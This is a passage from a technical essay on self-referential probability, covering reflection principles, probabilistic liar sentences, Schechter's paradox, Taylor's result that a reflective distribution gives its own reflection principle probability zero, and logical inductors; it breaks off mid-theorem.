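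Treating probability 1 as proof is riskier. A system that accepted everything with probability 1 as fact would accept G, and later evidence could not correct the error. A comment on *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* argues that a distribution doesn't need a theory that proves useful facts about it, as long as it is not dogmatic about falsehoods concerning itself. It can then learn the facts by conditioning on observations of its own probabilities. This works for an observation like "P('G') > 0.999" but fails for "P('G') = 1", because that sentence has probability 0 and the usual formula for conditioning would divide by 0.

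The procrastination paradox also seems to need an exact comparison. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) describes it as reasoning that lets an agent put off an important task forever. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a version with an endless sequence of agents, one of whom must press a button. Each agent has to press it if the probability that a later agent will do so is below 1, and may otherwise do nothing. If the probability that someone presses at step i or later were below 1, the probability that someone presses after step i would also be below 1. Agent i would then have to press, which would make the first probability 1, a contradiction. The probability is therefore 1 at every step, so every agent may do nothing, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if nobody ever presses the button.

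According to the post, Christiano's logic also fails the same test. ℙ can be certain that a press will happen even though it never does, because nonstandard models can place the press at a nonstandard step, later than every ordinary one.

The trouble comes from the endless sequence of agents, not from the exact comparison with 1. If agents have to press only when the probability is below 0.99, the same argument shows that the probability is at least 0.99 at every step, so again nobody needs to press. If the sequence has a last agent, who knows that nobody will come later, the button gets pressed.

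Some commenters on that post doubted that such infinite problems matter in practice. Another replied that a person sees at once that the button must be pressed now, and that a theory of good reasoning should capture this. Fallenstein suggested considering only payoffs that very late actions barely affect. If a press at step n is worth 1/2ⁿ, for example, pressing at step 0 is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 1/2, so an infinitesimal error cannot make waiting look better. But some goals don't have such payoffs. One commenter asked whether a wonderful civilization that lasts for some finite time could ever be almost as good as one that lasts forever.

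Infinitesimal errors cause trouble when an agent divides one tiny probability by another. Gary Drescher gave an example in the discussion of the 2013 draft. Let G be the liar with threshold 0.1, so that ℙ(G) = 0.1. Action A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always pays 5. A is worth 9 on average, so the agent should take it. But suppose the agent evaluates each action using probabilities conditional on taking it, and ℙ assigns probability 1 to the agent taking B. Then P('the agent takes A') can be an infinitesimal ε, and P('G, and the agent takes A') can be 0.9ε. Both round to 0, as open-interval reflection requires, but their ratio is 0.9. The agent therefore expects only 1 from A and takes B, which confirms the belief that it would.

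Fallenstein had run into similar problems, and suggested trying an agent that calculates the expected payoff of each action directly, without conditioning on its own choice. In Drescher's example, such an agent would use the unconditional probability P('G'), which is infinitely close to 0.1, and would value A at 9 to within an infinitesimal.

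## Conditional forms of reflection

Drescher's agent made its mistake by using probabilities conditional on its own choice. Philosophers usually state reflection as a rule about conditional probabilities: the probability of A, given that A has probability r, should be r. The probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B, so it is defined only if B has positive probability.

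The rule is easiest to understand when the two probabilities belong to different people. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives the example of a person who defers completely to the local weather forecaster. Conditional on the forecaster's probability for rain being 60 per cent, the person's own probability is also 60 per cent. The person can defer in this way without knowing the forecast. If they think that forecasts of 20 and 80 per cent are equally likely and that no others are possible, their probability for rain is 50 per cent.

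### Later, rational and present credences

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that we should defer in this way to our own later credences. But if you expect, for example, to take a drug tomorrow that will convince you that you can fly, you shouldn't defer to that conviction today. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) therefore limits the rule to changes that the person regards as favorable, such as learning. It reverses the rule for unfavorable changes, so someone who has forgotten the date of a dental appointment should defer to the credences she had before she forgot.

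A different rule, which David Christensen calls Rational Reflection, concerns the credence that would be ideally rational in one's present situation. People can be unsure what that is. Schechter describes an objection from Adam Elga's work, which a small example illustrates. Suppose you don't know which of two credence functions is the rational one, and let A be the sentence that it is the first. The first function gives A a credence of 0.7, and the second gives it 0.4. If you learn that the rational credence in A is 0.7, you can infer that the first function is the rational one. A is then true, so your credence in it should be 1, not 0.7. Elga's amended rule, New Rational Reflection, allows for this. Given that a particular function is the rational one, your credence in A should be the credence that function gives A on the same information.

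We can also apply the rule to a person's own present credences. Van Fraassen called this case "uncontroversial", and Spohn explains that at present you don't know better than you actually know. This is the version that matters for ℙ and P. Its condition is about the credence a person has before learning anything new, as Campbell-Moore's example shows. An agent is certain that her credence in a fair coin landing heads is 1/2. The probability that she is certain of heads, given that the coin lands heads, is therefore 0, although she would be certain of heads if she learned that it had landed that way.

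In Spohn's version, the condition specifies your whole credence function. He shows that if we apply this version to beliefs about your own credences, you must be certain of your whole credence function, which is exact reflection again. Let A be the proposition that your credence function is P, where P is the function you actually have. The probability of A given A is 1, so the rule requires your present credence in A to be 1. Spohn's main principles cover only propositions about the external world, so they don't apply to the liar sentence G.

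### From exact values to intervals

A condition about the probability of a single sentence demands less:

ℙ(φ | P('φ') = r) = r, whenever "P('φ') = r" has positive probability.

The conditional rule would allow ℙ to be very unsure of its own probabilities. For example, ℙ could be evenly split between 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability of φ, which open-interval reflection forbids, as long as φ had the matching probability in each case. A distribution can also satisfy the rule trivially by giving probability 0 to every statement of an exact value.

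Cieśliński and colleagues prove that the rule is nevertheless inconsistent as an axiom. Let G be the liar with threshold 1, equivalent to "P('G') < 1". If "P('G') = 1" had positive probability, the rule would give G probability 1 conditional on it, but G is false under that condition. So "P('G') = 1" has probability 0, and G has probability 1. If the rule is an axiom, we have now proved that G has probability 1, and whatever we can prove has probability 1. Therefore "P('G') = 1" has probability 1 as well as 0. Under open-interval reflection, the argument still shows that G has probability 1, but it stops there because the theory T does not have the rule as an axiom.

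Exact values often have probability 0 for a more ordinary reason, namely that there are uncountably many of them. Brian Skyrms therefore stated the rule for intervals in 1980. For every interval I,

ℙ(φ | P('φ') is in I) is in I, whenever the condition has positive probability.

The liar sentence G with threshold p shows that no coherent distribution satisfies this form. Given "P('G') < p", the probability of G is 1, which is not below p. Given "P('G') ≥ p", the probability of G is 0, which is not at least p. The probabilities of these two conditions add up to 1, so at least one is positive, and the rule fails for that condition.

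Using only open intervals doesn't prevent the contradiction. The rule for (−1, p) can hold only if "P('G') < p" has probability 0. Then ℙ(G) = 0, and "P('G') ≥ p" has probability 1. Since p > 0, the condition for the interval (0, 2) also has probability 1, so the rule requires ℙ(G) to lie strictly between 0 and 2, which contradicts ℙ(G) = 0.

### Deferring to anyone about everything

The refutation of Skyrms's form doesn't assume that P stands for ℙ. P could be a forecaster's probability, or the objective chance of an event. Campbell-Moore uses this to argue against deference in general. Suppose that Ann defers to Bob at least to the following extent, for every sentence φ:

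- given that Bob's probability for φ is at least 1/2, Ann's is at least 1/2;
- given that Bob's probability for φ is not at least 1/2, Ann's is not at least 1/2.

Let π be a sentence equivalent to "Bob's probability for π is not at least 1/2". If Ann gives π a positive probability, then her probability for π given π is 1. But π is equivalent to the condition in the second rule, so that rule requires this probability to be below 1/2. If she gives π probability 0, then she gives its negation probability 1. Her probability for π given the negation is then 0, but the first rule requires it to be at least 1/2.

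The rules this affects include David Lewis's Principal Principle, on which our credences should match the objective chances. Philosophers already knew that the principle has trouble with "undermining" chances, which assign a nonzero probability to the chances being different from what they are. Campbell-Moore suggests that π makes all chances undermining, because chances that assigned probability 1 to their own values would satisfy exact reflection.

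The argument requires deference about every sentence, including π, so it does not apply to someone who defers to a forecaster only about the weather. But restricting the subject matter is not always enough, as Alice's promotion shows. Someone who knows her boss's rule should think that, given that Alice is confident she will get the promotion, she will not get it. They therefore cannot treat her as an expert on her own promotion.

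Cieśliński and colleagues raise a further difficulty for deference to one's later credences. A person may expect no new evidence for a while and have no reason to change her mind. If she is certain that her credences will stay the same, deferring to her later credences is the same as deferring to her present ones, and the contradiction returns. They prove that if her credences will in fact stay the same, the rule forbids her to be certain of this.

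### Failure only at an endpoint

No coherent distribution satisfies Skyrms's form for every sentence φ and rational interval (a, b), but open-interval reflection comes close to it.

If ℙ(φ) lies inside (a, b), then "a < P('φ') < b" has probability 1. Conditioning on a statement with probability 1 doesn't change any probabilities, so the conditional probability is ℙ(φ), which lies in the interval as required. If ℙ(φ) lies outside [a, b], the condition has probability 0 by the closed converse, and the rule doesn't apply. The rule can therefore fail only if ℙ(φ) equals a or b.

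At an endpoint the failure can be large. The liar with threshold 0.3 has probability 0.3, and conditioning on its own probability has these effects:

| Condition | Probability of the condition | Probability of G given the condition | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 < P('G') < 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | yes |
| 0 < P('G') < 0.3001 | 1 | 0.3 | yes |
| 0 < P('G') < 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | no |
| 0.3 ≤ P('G') ≤ 1 | 0.7 | 0 | no |
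| 0.4 < P('G') < 0.5 | 0 | undefined | does not apply |

Moving the upper bound from 0.3001 to 0.3 changes the conditional probability from 0.3 to 1. The same happens on (0, p) for any p below 1. For p = 1 the rule fails only slightly, because the conditional probability is 1 and must be strictly below 1. The rule never fails on a rational interval for a sentence with an irrational probability.

One consequence of conditional reflection still holds for every sentence. Spohn derives from van Fraassen's rule that a person's present credence must be the average of the later credences she might reach by favorable changes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The counterpart for ℙ is that ℙ(φ) must be the average value of P('φ') over the models. Open-interval reflection guarantees this up to an infinitesimal, because P('φ') is infinitely close to ℙ(φ) in almost all the models, by weight.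 The failures in the table therefore don't noticeably affect an agent who uses P only to calculate averages.

### Schechter's paradox

Conditioning can never raise a probability of 0, so a very weak version of the rule might still be safe. It requires the credence in A, conditional on the credence in A being 0, to be 0. Elga's objection to Rational Reflection doesn't affect this version, which follows from several weaker principles in the literature. One is Kevin Dorst's Simple Trust, which requires the credence in A, conditional on the rational credence in A being at most r, to be at most r. Setting r to 0 gives the weak rule.

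Schechter restates the rule without conditional credences. The sentence "A, and Cr(A) = 0", where Cr(A) is the rational credence in A, must have credence 0. This resembles Moore's paradox, the oddity of asserting "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining". The rule is also a minimal ban on *akratic* belief, which means believing something while thinking it irrational to do so.

Now let L be a sentence that is provably equivalent to "Cr(L) = 0". The paradox takes five steps:

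1. By the weak rule, "L, and Cr(L) = 0" has credence 0.
2. "Cr(L) = 0" is equivalent to L, so "L and L" has credence 0.
3. Therefore L has credence 0.
4. L is equivalent to the statement that it has credence 0, so we have proved L.
5. Anything we can prove has a credence above 0, so L does not have credence 0, which contradicts step 3.

Schechter's argument uses much weaker logic than Caie's paradox. He uses only simple facts about "and", the principle that a sentence equivalent to one with credence 0 also has credence 0, and the principle in step 5. He doesn't need argument by cases, excluded middle, or any principle about negation. He explicitly allows the proof in step 5 to use the weak rule.

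He sees at least five ways out, all with significant drawbacks. We could reject the weak rule, but that seems to mean giving up the search for any acceptable ban on akratic belief. Some philosophers would accept this. *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* argues that there are good reasons to doubt such bans, including New Rational Reflection. The question is still open. Christensen (2026) writes in *Thoroughly Modest Believing* that many reject the possibility of rational akrasia and others defend it.

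Schechter's second paradox is an objection to accepting the contradiction and adopting a logic that tolerates it. The paradox is modelled on Curry's paradox about truth and uses a similar rule to give credence 1 to every sentence, which no rational agent could accept. Another option is to say that L has no rational credence, so that the weak rule doesn't apply to it. The drawback of this option is that some apparently meaningful sentences have no rational credence. Bowen makes a similar proposal, which is to suspend judgment about the probabilistic liar.

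The remaining options are to reject one of the principles about credence, for example by using a hierarchy of credence symbols, or one of the principles of logic. Some logicians deny that "A and A" is equivalent to A, which would block the inference from step 2 to step 3, but the equivalence is hard to doubt. Schechter published the paradox in the journal *Analysis* in 2024, and nobody seems to have published a direct reply.

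### Testing the paradox on ℙ

The distributions that Christiano and his co-authors proved to exist are a test case. If ℙ denotes the credences and P the symbol, L becomes the sentence Z, which is equivalent to "P('Z') = 0" and has probability 0.

The weak rule holds for ℙ and every sentence φ. If ℙ(φ) is positive, then "P('φ') = 0" has probability 0, by the argument already used for Z, so the conjunction "φ, and P('φ') = 0" also has probability 0. If ℙ(φ) is 0, the conjunction has probability 0 because it includes φ.

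Steps 1 to 3 are therefore correct for ℙ and show that ℙ(Z) = 0. The argument fails at step 4. We established ℙ(Z) = 0 from outside the language, while Z is equivalent to the sentence "P('Z') = 0" in the language. If we read P as ℙ, Z is true. But T does not prove Z, because ℙ gives probability 1 to everything that T proves.

Schechter's construction has a corresponding step. The diagonal lemma gives him a sentence about a function symbol applied to a code number, and he says this sentence is "presumably" provably equivalent to the claim about the credence itself. No such equivalence is provable for ℙ and P.

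If we still call our reasoning about ℙ a proof of Z, then ℙ violates the premise in step 5, that anything we can prove, perhaps with the help of the weak rule, has a credence above 0. ℙ satisfies this premise for proofs from the axioms of T, but not for proofs that use the weak rule. Rejecting this principle about credence doesn't require a hierarchy, since ℙ is coherent over the whole language.

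It does require a true sentence with probability 0. Schechter considers the principle that no truth has credence 0. He notes that it fails in some infinite cases, such as a dart landing on one exact point, but that L does not seem to be a case of this kind. ℙ is closer to such a case, since P('Z') is infinitesimal and ℙ assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('Z') differs from 0.

The Curry-like paradox stops at the same step. Its rule is that adding B to the conjunction "A, and Cr(A) = Cr(A and B)" doesn't change the credence. This also holds for ℙ. If A and "A and B" have different probabilities, a rational number lies between them, so ℙ assigns probability 1 to the claim that their P-values differ, and the conjunction has probability 0 with or without B. If they have the same probability, "A and not B" has probability 0, so adding B makes no difference.

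A third rule, from one of Schechter's footnotes, mirrors the weak rule by requiring that "A, and Cr(A) is not 1" not have credence 1. It fails outright when A is the liar with threshold 1. ℙ assigns probability 1 both to this liar and to the claim that its probability is below 1, so the conjunction has probability 1. The rule amounts to requiring that "P('A') = 1" have positive probability whenever ℙ(A) is 1. This requirement is part of the two-way principle for open intervals, to which the same liar was a counterexample. Simple Trust also fails for every rational r strictly between 0 and 1. If K is equivalent to "P('K') ≤ r", then K has probability r, but its probability conditional on P('K') ≤ r is 1.

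So ℙ satisfies the weak rule, but the rule isn't available to it as a premise. Schechter would count this as a serious drawback. He observes that supporters of such rules regard them as something like conceptual truths, which anyone may use in a proof. For readers who disagree, he has a fallback for an earlier version of the paradox, which needs only a credence above 0 in the relevant instance of the rule and the principle that whatever follows from a sentence with positive credence also has positive credence.

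ℙ satisfies that principle, so it may have to assign the instance probability 0. Let Z⁺ be the conjunction "Z, and P('Z') = 0", which is provably equivalent to Z. By the weak rule, ℙ(Z⁺) = 0, and the corresponding sentence in the language is "P('Z⁺') = 0". Suppose that ℙ assigns probability 1 to P being coherent, as some distributions that satisfy open-interval reflection do. It then assigns probability 1 to P('Z⁺') = P('Z'). It also assigns probability 1 to P('Z') > 0, so "P('Z⁺') = 0" has probability 0. Such a distribution satisfies the weak rule for every sentence, but assigns probability 1 to P violating the rule for Z by an infinitesimal amount.

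## Why the distribution cannot believe its own reflection principle

Some distributions satisfy the weak rule for every sentence but assign probability 1 to the claim that P violates it. Every distribution that satisfies open-interval reflection has a similar problem.

Open-interval reflection, which we state from outside the language, makes ℙ certain of infinitely many separate interval statements, but none of these mentions reflection. To believe the principle itself, ℙ would have to give probability 1 to a different sentence, *inner reflection*, which is about P:

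for every sentence φ and all rational a and b, if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1.

This is a single sentence of the language, because "every sentence φ" can be expressed as "every number that codes a sentence". ℙ can be certain of every true interval statement without believing inner reflection, just as a person might be right about each of her own opinions and still doubt that she always is. No coherent ℙ that satisfies open-interval reflection can believe both inner reflection and the coherence of P.

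### The refutation

Let R be the sentence "P is coherent and satisfies inner reflection". Coherence here means the rules for sentences, stated for P instead of ℙ. For example, P must give the same value to any two sentences that T proves equivalent. Let G be the liar sentence with threshold 1, which has probability 1.

Suppose R is true in some model and P('G') < 1 there. By inner reflection, P assigns 1 to the sentence "P('G') < 1". T proves that this sentence is equivalent to G, so P('G') is also 1, a contradiction. Therefore P('G') = 1 and G is false in every model of R.

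If R had positive probability, G would be false in models with positive total weight, so ℙ(G) would be below 1. But open-interval reflection requires ℙ(G) = 1, so R has probability 0.

Jessica Taylor proved this result. It was already known that ℙ could not assign R probability 1, but not whether ℙ could assign R a fairly high probability, or at least a nonzero one.

Liars with other thresholds give weaker bounds. If G has threshold p, the same reasoning shows that P('G') is exactly p in every model of R, so G is false in all of them. The models in which G is false have total weight 1 − p, so ℙ(R) is at most 1 − p. This bound is 0.7 for p = 0.3, 0.01 for p = 0.99, and 0 for p = 1.

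### A true principle with probability 0

R is true if we read P as ℙ, since ℙ is coherent and satisfies open-interval reflection. It is therefore a true sentence with probability 0, like the sentence Z equivalent to "P('Z') = 0". This matters more for R than for the artificial sentence Z, because R is the general principle that makes the probabilities ℙ assigns to statements about itself reliable.

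R is consistent, and other distributions can believe it. R is true in the model that consists of the ordinary whole and real numbers and interprets P('φ') as ℙ(φ) for every φ. Let Q be the distribution that puts all its weight on this model. Q is coherent and gives R probability 1, but it doesn't satisfy open-interval reflection. If G is the liar with threshold 1, then P('G') = 1 in the model, so G is false there. Q therefore gives G probability 0, but it gives probability 1 to the statement that P('G') = 1. R holds in the model only because the symbol P describes ℙ instead of Q.

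R has two parts, and ℙ can believe one of them. As mentioned earlier, some distributions that satisfy open-interval reflection are certain that P is coherent. They must then give probability 0 to inner reflection. The two models for the liar with threshold 0.3 show how badly a coherent P can violate it:

- In M₋, P('G') is infinitesimally below 0.3. Inner reflection requires P to give the value 1 to "P('G') < 0.3". But that sentence is equivalent to G, so a coherent P gives it a value of about 0.3.
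- In M₊, P('G') is infinitesimally above 0.3. Inner reflection requires P to give the value 1 to "P('G') > 0.3". But that sentence is incompatible with G, so a coherent P gives it at most about 0.7.

The weak rule fails for Z only by an infinitesimal amount, but here the required and actual values differ by 0.7 in one model and at least 0.3 in the other. An infinitesimal error about G's probability becomes a large one when the question is which side of 0.3 that probability lies on.

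### Conditioning on the principle

Taylor's result came out of work with Christiano and Fallenstein on a probabilistic logic that could reason about reflective oracles, and so about itself. They hoped that ℙ would assign positive probability to its own reflection principle, R. Conditioning on R would then raise its probability to 1, and repeating the process would add further reflective power. But ℙ(R) is 0, so conditioning on R would require dividing by 0.

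The 2013 draft had left open the possibility of a weaker principle. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that it was unknown whether any version of reflection could be true of ℙ, be believed by ℙ and still capture what makes reflection interesting.

The closed converse lets us infer facts about ℙ from ℙ's beliefs, but it is not a separate candidate, because its inner version is equivalent to inner reflection for a coherent P. The inner version is that if P gives a positive value to "a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b", then P('φ') lies in [a, b]. If P('φ') is above b, this implies that P gives 0 to "P('φ') ≤ b", and therefore 1 to "P('φ') > b". The same argument for values below a gives the other half.

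### When principles about probability are axioms

Cieśliński and colleagues face a related obstacle with a theory whose axioms include principles about probability. Its rule of *necessitation* lets us infer that φ has probability 1 once we have proved φ. They justify the rule by arguing that the principles of rational probability are necessary truths, so anything we prove from them is necessary too. So the rule also applies when the proof of φ uses principles about probability. Open-interval reflection guarantees much less, because ℙ need only be certain of what T proves, and T has no axioms about P.

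The earlier proof that their iteration principle is inconsistent depends on necessitation. The principle states that if φ has probability 1, then "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1. The proof uses the principle to derive the liar G with threshold 1. Necessitation then gives G probability 1, which contradicts G. As Cieśliński and colleagues point out, we may apply necessitation to a sentence derived this way only if the iteration principle is an axiom. Their proof therefore doesn't rule out models of the original theory in which the principle happens to be true for every φ.

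They also consider three related principles. The following table compares their results with what is true of a distribution that satisfies open-interval reflection:

| Principle | True if P is read as ℙ? | Consistent as an added axiom? |
|---|---|---|
| If P('φ') = 1, then "P('φ') = 1" has probability 1 | no | no |
| If P('φ') < 1, then "P('φ') < 1" has probability 1 | yes | no |
| If "P('φ') < 1" has probability 1, then P('φ') < 1 | no | no |
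| If "P('φ') = 1" has probability 1, then P('φ') = 1 | yes | yes |

The liar sentence with threshold 1 is the counterexample in both rows marked "no" in the middle column. It has probability 1, but ℙ also assigns probability 1 to the statement that the liar's probability is below 1.

The second row is the only instance of inner reflection that the refutation of R used. As an axiom, it leads to a contradiction by nearly the same proof. If P('G') were below 1, then "P('G') < 1" would have probability 1, and so would G. Hence P('G') = 1, which refutes G. By necessitation, ¬G then has probability 1, a contradiction. The proof for ℙ ends differently because no rule requires ℙ(¬G) = 1. The contradiction comes instead from open-interval reflection, which requires ℙ(G) = 1. In both cases, the principle can consistently describe a distribution, and the contradiction arises only when we also require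 the distribution to assign the principle probability 1.

Necessitation has a similar limit. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that no consistent extension of their theory proves the general statement "everything this theory proves has probability 1", although the rule applies to each theorem separately. Suppose that some extension S does prove the statement. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "S proves D, and D does not have probability 1". The general statement contradicts D, so S proves ¬D. By necessitation, S also proves that ¬D has probability 1, and hence that D has probability 0. From this and the general statement, S proves that S does not prove D. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so S proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is inconsistent.

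They leave open whether a conditional version could work. In that version, the probability of each sentence x given that S proves x would be 1, provided that "S proves x" has a probability above 0.

A distribution that satisfies open-interval reflection can be certain that P gives every theorem of T the value 1. This certainty doesn't conflict with the result that the distribution cannot believe its own reflection principle, because the statement it is certain of is about the theorems of T, and T doesn't prove that statement.

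### The Curry sentence

By Löb's theorem, an ordinary theory can prove "if θ is provable, then θ" only if it proves θ. The closed converse seems to give much more, because if ℙ assigns any positive probability to "P('θ') = 1", then ℙ(θ) is 1, for every θ. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* concludes that either the existence theorem contains a mistake or Löb's argument must fail for probabilities. The writer had checked the existence theorem, and so looked for the step that fails in Löb's argument.

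Löb's argument is a careful version of Curry's paradox, which the post illustrates with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. So if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what the sentence states, so it is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

For provability, we take a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then θ". For probability, we return to the sentence L from the attempt to settle truth-tellers, for which T proves

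L ↔ (if P('L') > 0, then P('θ') = 1).

The two arguments run in parallel until the last steps:

| Provability | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suppose L is provable. | Suppose ℙ(L) > 0. |
| Then it is provable that L is provable. | Then "P('L') > 0" has probability 1. |
| So θ is provable. | So "P('θ') = 1" has positive probability. |
| So θ, by the assumption of Löb's theorem. | So ℙ(θ) = 1, by the closed converse. |
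| We have proved that if L is provable, then θ. This is L, so L is provable. | We have proved that if ℙ(L) > 0, then ℙ(θ) = 1. This is L with P read as ℙ. |
| Therefore θ. | Nothing follows about ℙ(L). |

If an open condition such as "P('L') > 0" is true of ℙ, open-interval reflection lets us infer that ℙ believes it. The closed converse lets us infer that a closed condition such as "P('θ') = 1" is true of ℙ if ℙ believes it. The probability argument stops at L, which amounts to the closed condition "P('L') = 0 or P('θ') = 1". We would have to infer that ℙ believes this condition from the fact that it is true of ℙ, and open-interval reflection allows that inference only for open conditions.

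If ℙ(θ) is below 1, the argument also shows that ℙ(L) = 0, since a positive ℙ(L) would make ℙ(θ) equal to 1. ℙ then assigns probability 0 to a sentence whose content we have just proved about ℙ. The converse fails, because ℙ(L) can also be 0 when ℙ(θ) is 1. For example, let θ be the liar with threshold 1. Then ℙ(θ) = 1, but "P('θ') = 1" has probability 0, so apart from models with total weight 0, L is true only in models where P('L') = 0. If ℙ(L) were positive, the models where P('L') = 0 would also have total weight 0, which would make ℙ(L) = 0, a contradiction. So ℙ(L) is 0.

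Moving the threshold in L doesn't repair the argument. The second row of the table needs an open condition on P('L'), such as "P('L') > c" for some c between 0 and 1. But a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so L is then equivalent to "P('L') ≤ c or θ is highly probable", and the first of these conditions is closed. Changing the "if" part to "P('L') ≥ c" makes that condition open, but then the second row fails. According to the post, we can switch between open and closed conditions by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of precision, but even that loss breaks the argument.

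When θ is "0 = 1", the second half of L has probability 0 and we can ignore it. The repaired sentence L then behaves like the liar G with threshold c if it uses "P('L') ≥ c", and like K, which is equivalent to "P('K') ≤ c", if it uses "P('L') > c". In both cases L has probability c. The original Curry sentence behaves like Z and has probability 0.

Belief in R would also supply the missing step. Everything in the probability column up to the fifth row uses only coherence and reflection. If R is true in a model, we can repeat the same reasoning there with P in place of ℙ to show that L is true in the model. T therefore proves "if R, then L", so ℙ(R) is at most ℙ(L). Choose "0 = 1" as θ. Then ℙ(L) is 0, and so is ℙ(R), which gives a second proof of Taylor's result. If ℙ(R) were 1, ℙ(L) would also be 1, and the argument would work for every θ, including "0 = 1".

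### Allowing an error inside the principle

Inner reflection demands exact agreement inside the language, so it is natural to try relaxing it. In the discussion of Taylor's post, one reader, who was looking for a way around the procrastination paradox, suggested widening the inner interval by a fixed amount ε. Here ε is an ordinary positive number such as 0.01, not an infinitesimal. A reply relaxed the required certainty as well:

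if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε') > 1 − ε.

Let ψ be the sentence "a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε", where ε > 0. For each particular φ, a and b, every ℙ that satisfies open-interval reflection gives probability 1 to the sentence "if a < P('φ') < b, then P('ψ') > 1 − ε". If "a < P('φ') < b" has probability 0, the implication has probability 1 automatically. Otherwise, the closed converse of reflection implies that ℙ(φ) lies in [a, b], and therefore strictly between a − ε and b + ε. Open-interval reflection then gives ℙ(ψ) = 1. Since 1 > 1 − ε, a second use of reflection gives "P('ψ') > 1 − ε" probability 1, so the implication also has probability 1.

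Both changes matter. If we lower the certainty but keep the original interval, the liar with threshold 0.3 is a counterexample. With ε = 0.01 and the interval (−1, 0.3), the condition "P('G') < 0.3" has probability 0.3. ℙ therefore assigns probability 1 to P giving that sentence a value below 0.31, while the conclusion requires a value above 0.99. The conditional is true only where its condition is false, so the conditional has probability 0.7. If we widen the interval but still require P('ψ') = 1, the second use of reflection would have to establish an exact value, which it can't do.

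The goal in the discussion was for ℙ to assign probability 1 to the *general* statement, which covers all φ, a and b at once. This doesn't follow from ℙ assigning probability 1 to each instance. All the instances for ordinary sentences hold together in models with a total weight of 1. But these models are nonstandard, so they also contain codes for "sentences" of nonstandard length. The general statement covers those as well, and the proof above doesn't apply to them.

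There is also some reason to think the general version is impossible. The person who gave the proof for single sentences recalled that Christiano had an argument against the general version for small enough ε, but did not remember how it worked. A later reply suggested building a liar from a Lipschitz function without an approximate fixed point. A Lipschitz function magnifies the distance between two inputs by at most some fixed factor, so it has no sudden jumps. An approximate fixed point is an input that the function moves only slightly.

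No such function exists for a single probability, because every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has an exact fixed point. The same is true for any finite number of probabilities, so the construction would need infinitely many sentences that refer to one another's probabilities.

With infinitely many numbers, such functions exist. One acts on sequences x₁, x₂, x₃, … of numbers between 0 and 1 that tend to 0. It doubles every term, replaces anything above 1 with 1, and puts a 1 at the front. It at most doubles the distance between two sequences, measured by the largest difference between corresponding terms. If it changed no term of some sequence by more than 0.1, the first term of that sequence would be at least 0.9, because the new first term is 1. Doubling a number that large and capping the result at 1 gives 1, so the second term would also be at least 0.9. The same would hold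 for every later term, so the sequence could not tend to 0.

This example doesn't refute the relaxed principle, because it works only if the sequences must tend to 0, and coherence doesn't require the probabilities of an arbitrary list of sentences to do so. Without that requirement, the sequence 1, 1, 1, … is a fixed point. A refutation would need a function that the language can express and that has no approximate fixed point among all the values P might take.

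The person who proposed the construction asked for someone to check it and write it up, and warned that it might rule out only a slightly stronger principle than the one under discussion. Nobody in the discussion completed the proof or found a distribution that believes the general version. One reader asked whether ε could vary with the sentence φ. The reply was that this might work, but there was no obvious rule for choosing ε.

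## Reasoners that compute, with errors that shrink over time

The relaxed principle allowed a fixed error ε. A reasoner that revises its probabilities every day can instead let the error shrink. Unlike a distribution of the kind in the 2013 theorem, such a reasoner can be a computer program.

### Why a program cannot be coherent

We have already seen one proof that no program computes a coherent distribution over Peano arithmetic. A liar gives a more direct one. Suppose that a program A takes any sentence and outputs its probability under some coherent ℙ, correct to within 1/4. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C for which arithmetic proves

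C ↔ program A, run on 'C', outputs a number below 1/2.

A halts on 'C', so arithmetic can verify the computation step by step and prove what A outputs. If the output is below 1/2, arithmetic proves C, so ℙ(C) = 1 and the output should have been at least 3/4. If the output is 1/2 or more, arithmetic refutes C, so ℙ(C) = 0 and the output should have been at most 1/4.

The sentence C describes the program itself and doesn't contain the symbol P. A finished computation has the same output in every model, so the value can't be infinitesimally below the threshold. The underlying obstacle is that a coherent distribution must give probability 1 to the output of every computation that terminates, as Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) explain in *Inductive Coherence*.

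A program can still approach a coherent distribution in the limit by producing guesses that converge to each probability. Mercier and colleagues construct an example by extending arithmetic to a complete theory one sentence at a time, much as in the proof of the theorem credited to Gaifman, and mixing several such theories. But we don't know at any finite stage how close a guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that such a distribution is useless to finite beings. The limit-computable distribution that satisfies open-interval reflection has the same drawback.

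### Prices that no trader can exploit

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) ask for probabilities that behave well while they are still being computed. They treat probabilities as prices: on each day n, a program sets a price ℙₙ(φ) for each sentence φ, and a share of φ pays $1 if φ is true. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares that a program can generate in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" cost 50 cents every day, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each share once the proof appeared. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

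"Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al.) proves that logical inductors exist. A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges, and the limits form a coherent distribution. No program can compute those limits, by the argument about C. The prices on any particular day may be incoherent.

### Self-knowledge with a margin

Since a program sets the prices, the language can refer to them without a new symbol. The arithmetical term Pₙ('φ') describes running the program to find the price of φ on day n. This term has its correct value in every model. A logical inductor can be uncertain about today's price only because it has not yet computed its own program's output.

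The self-knowledge theorem concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and sequences of bounds aₙ and bₙ, all of which an efficient program can generate. For every efficiently computable sequence of positive rational numbers δₙ that tends to 0, there are positive rational numbers εₙ, also tending to 0, such that for every n:

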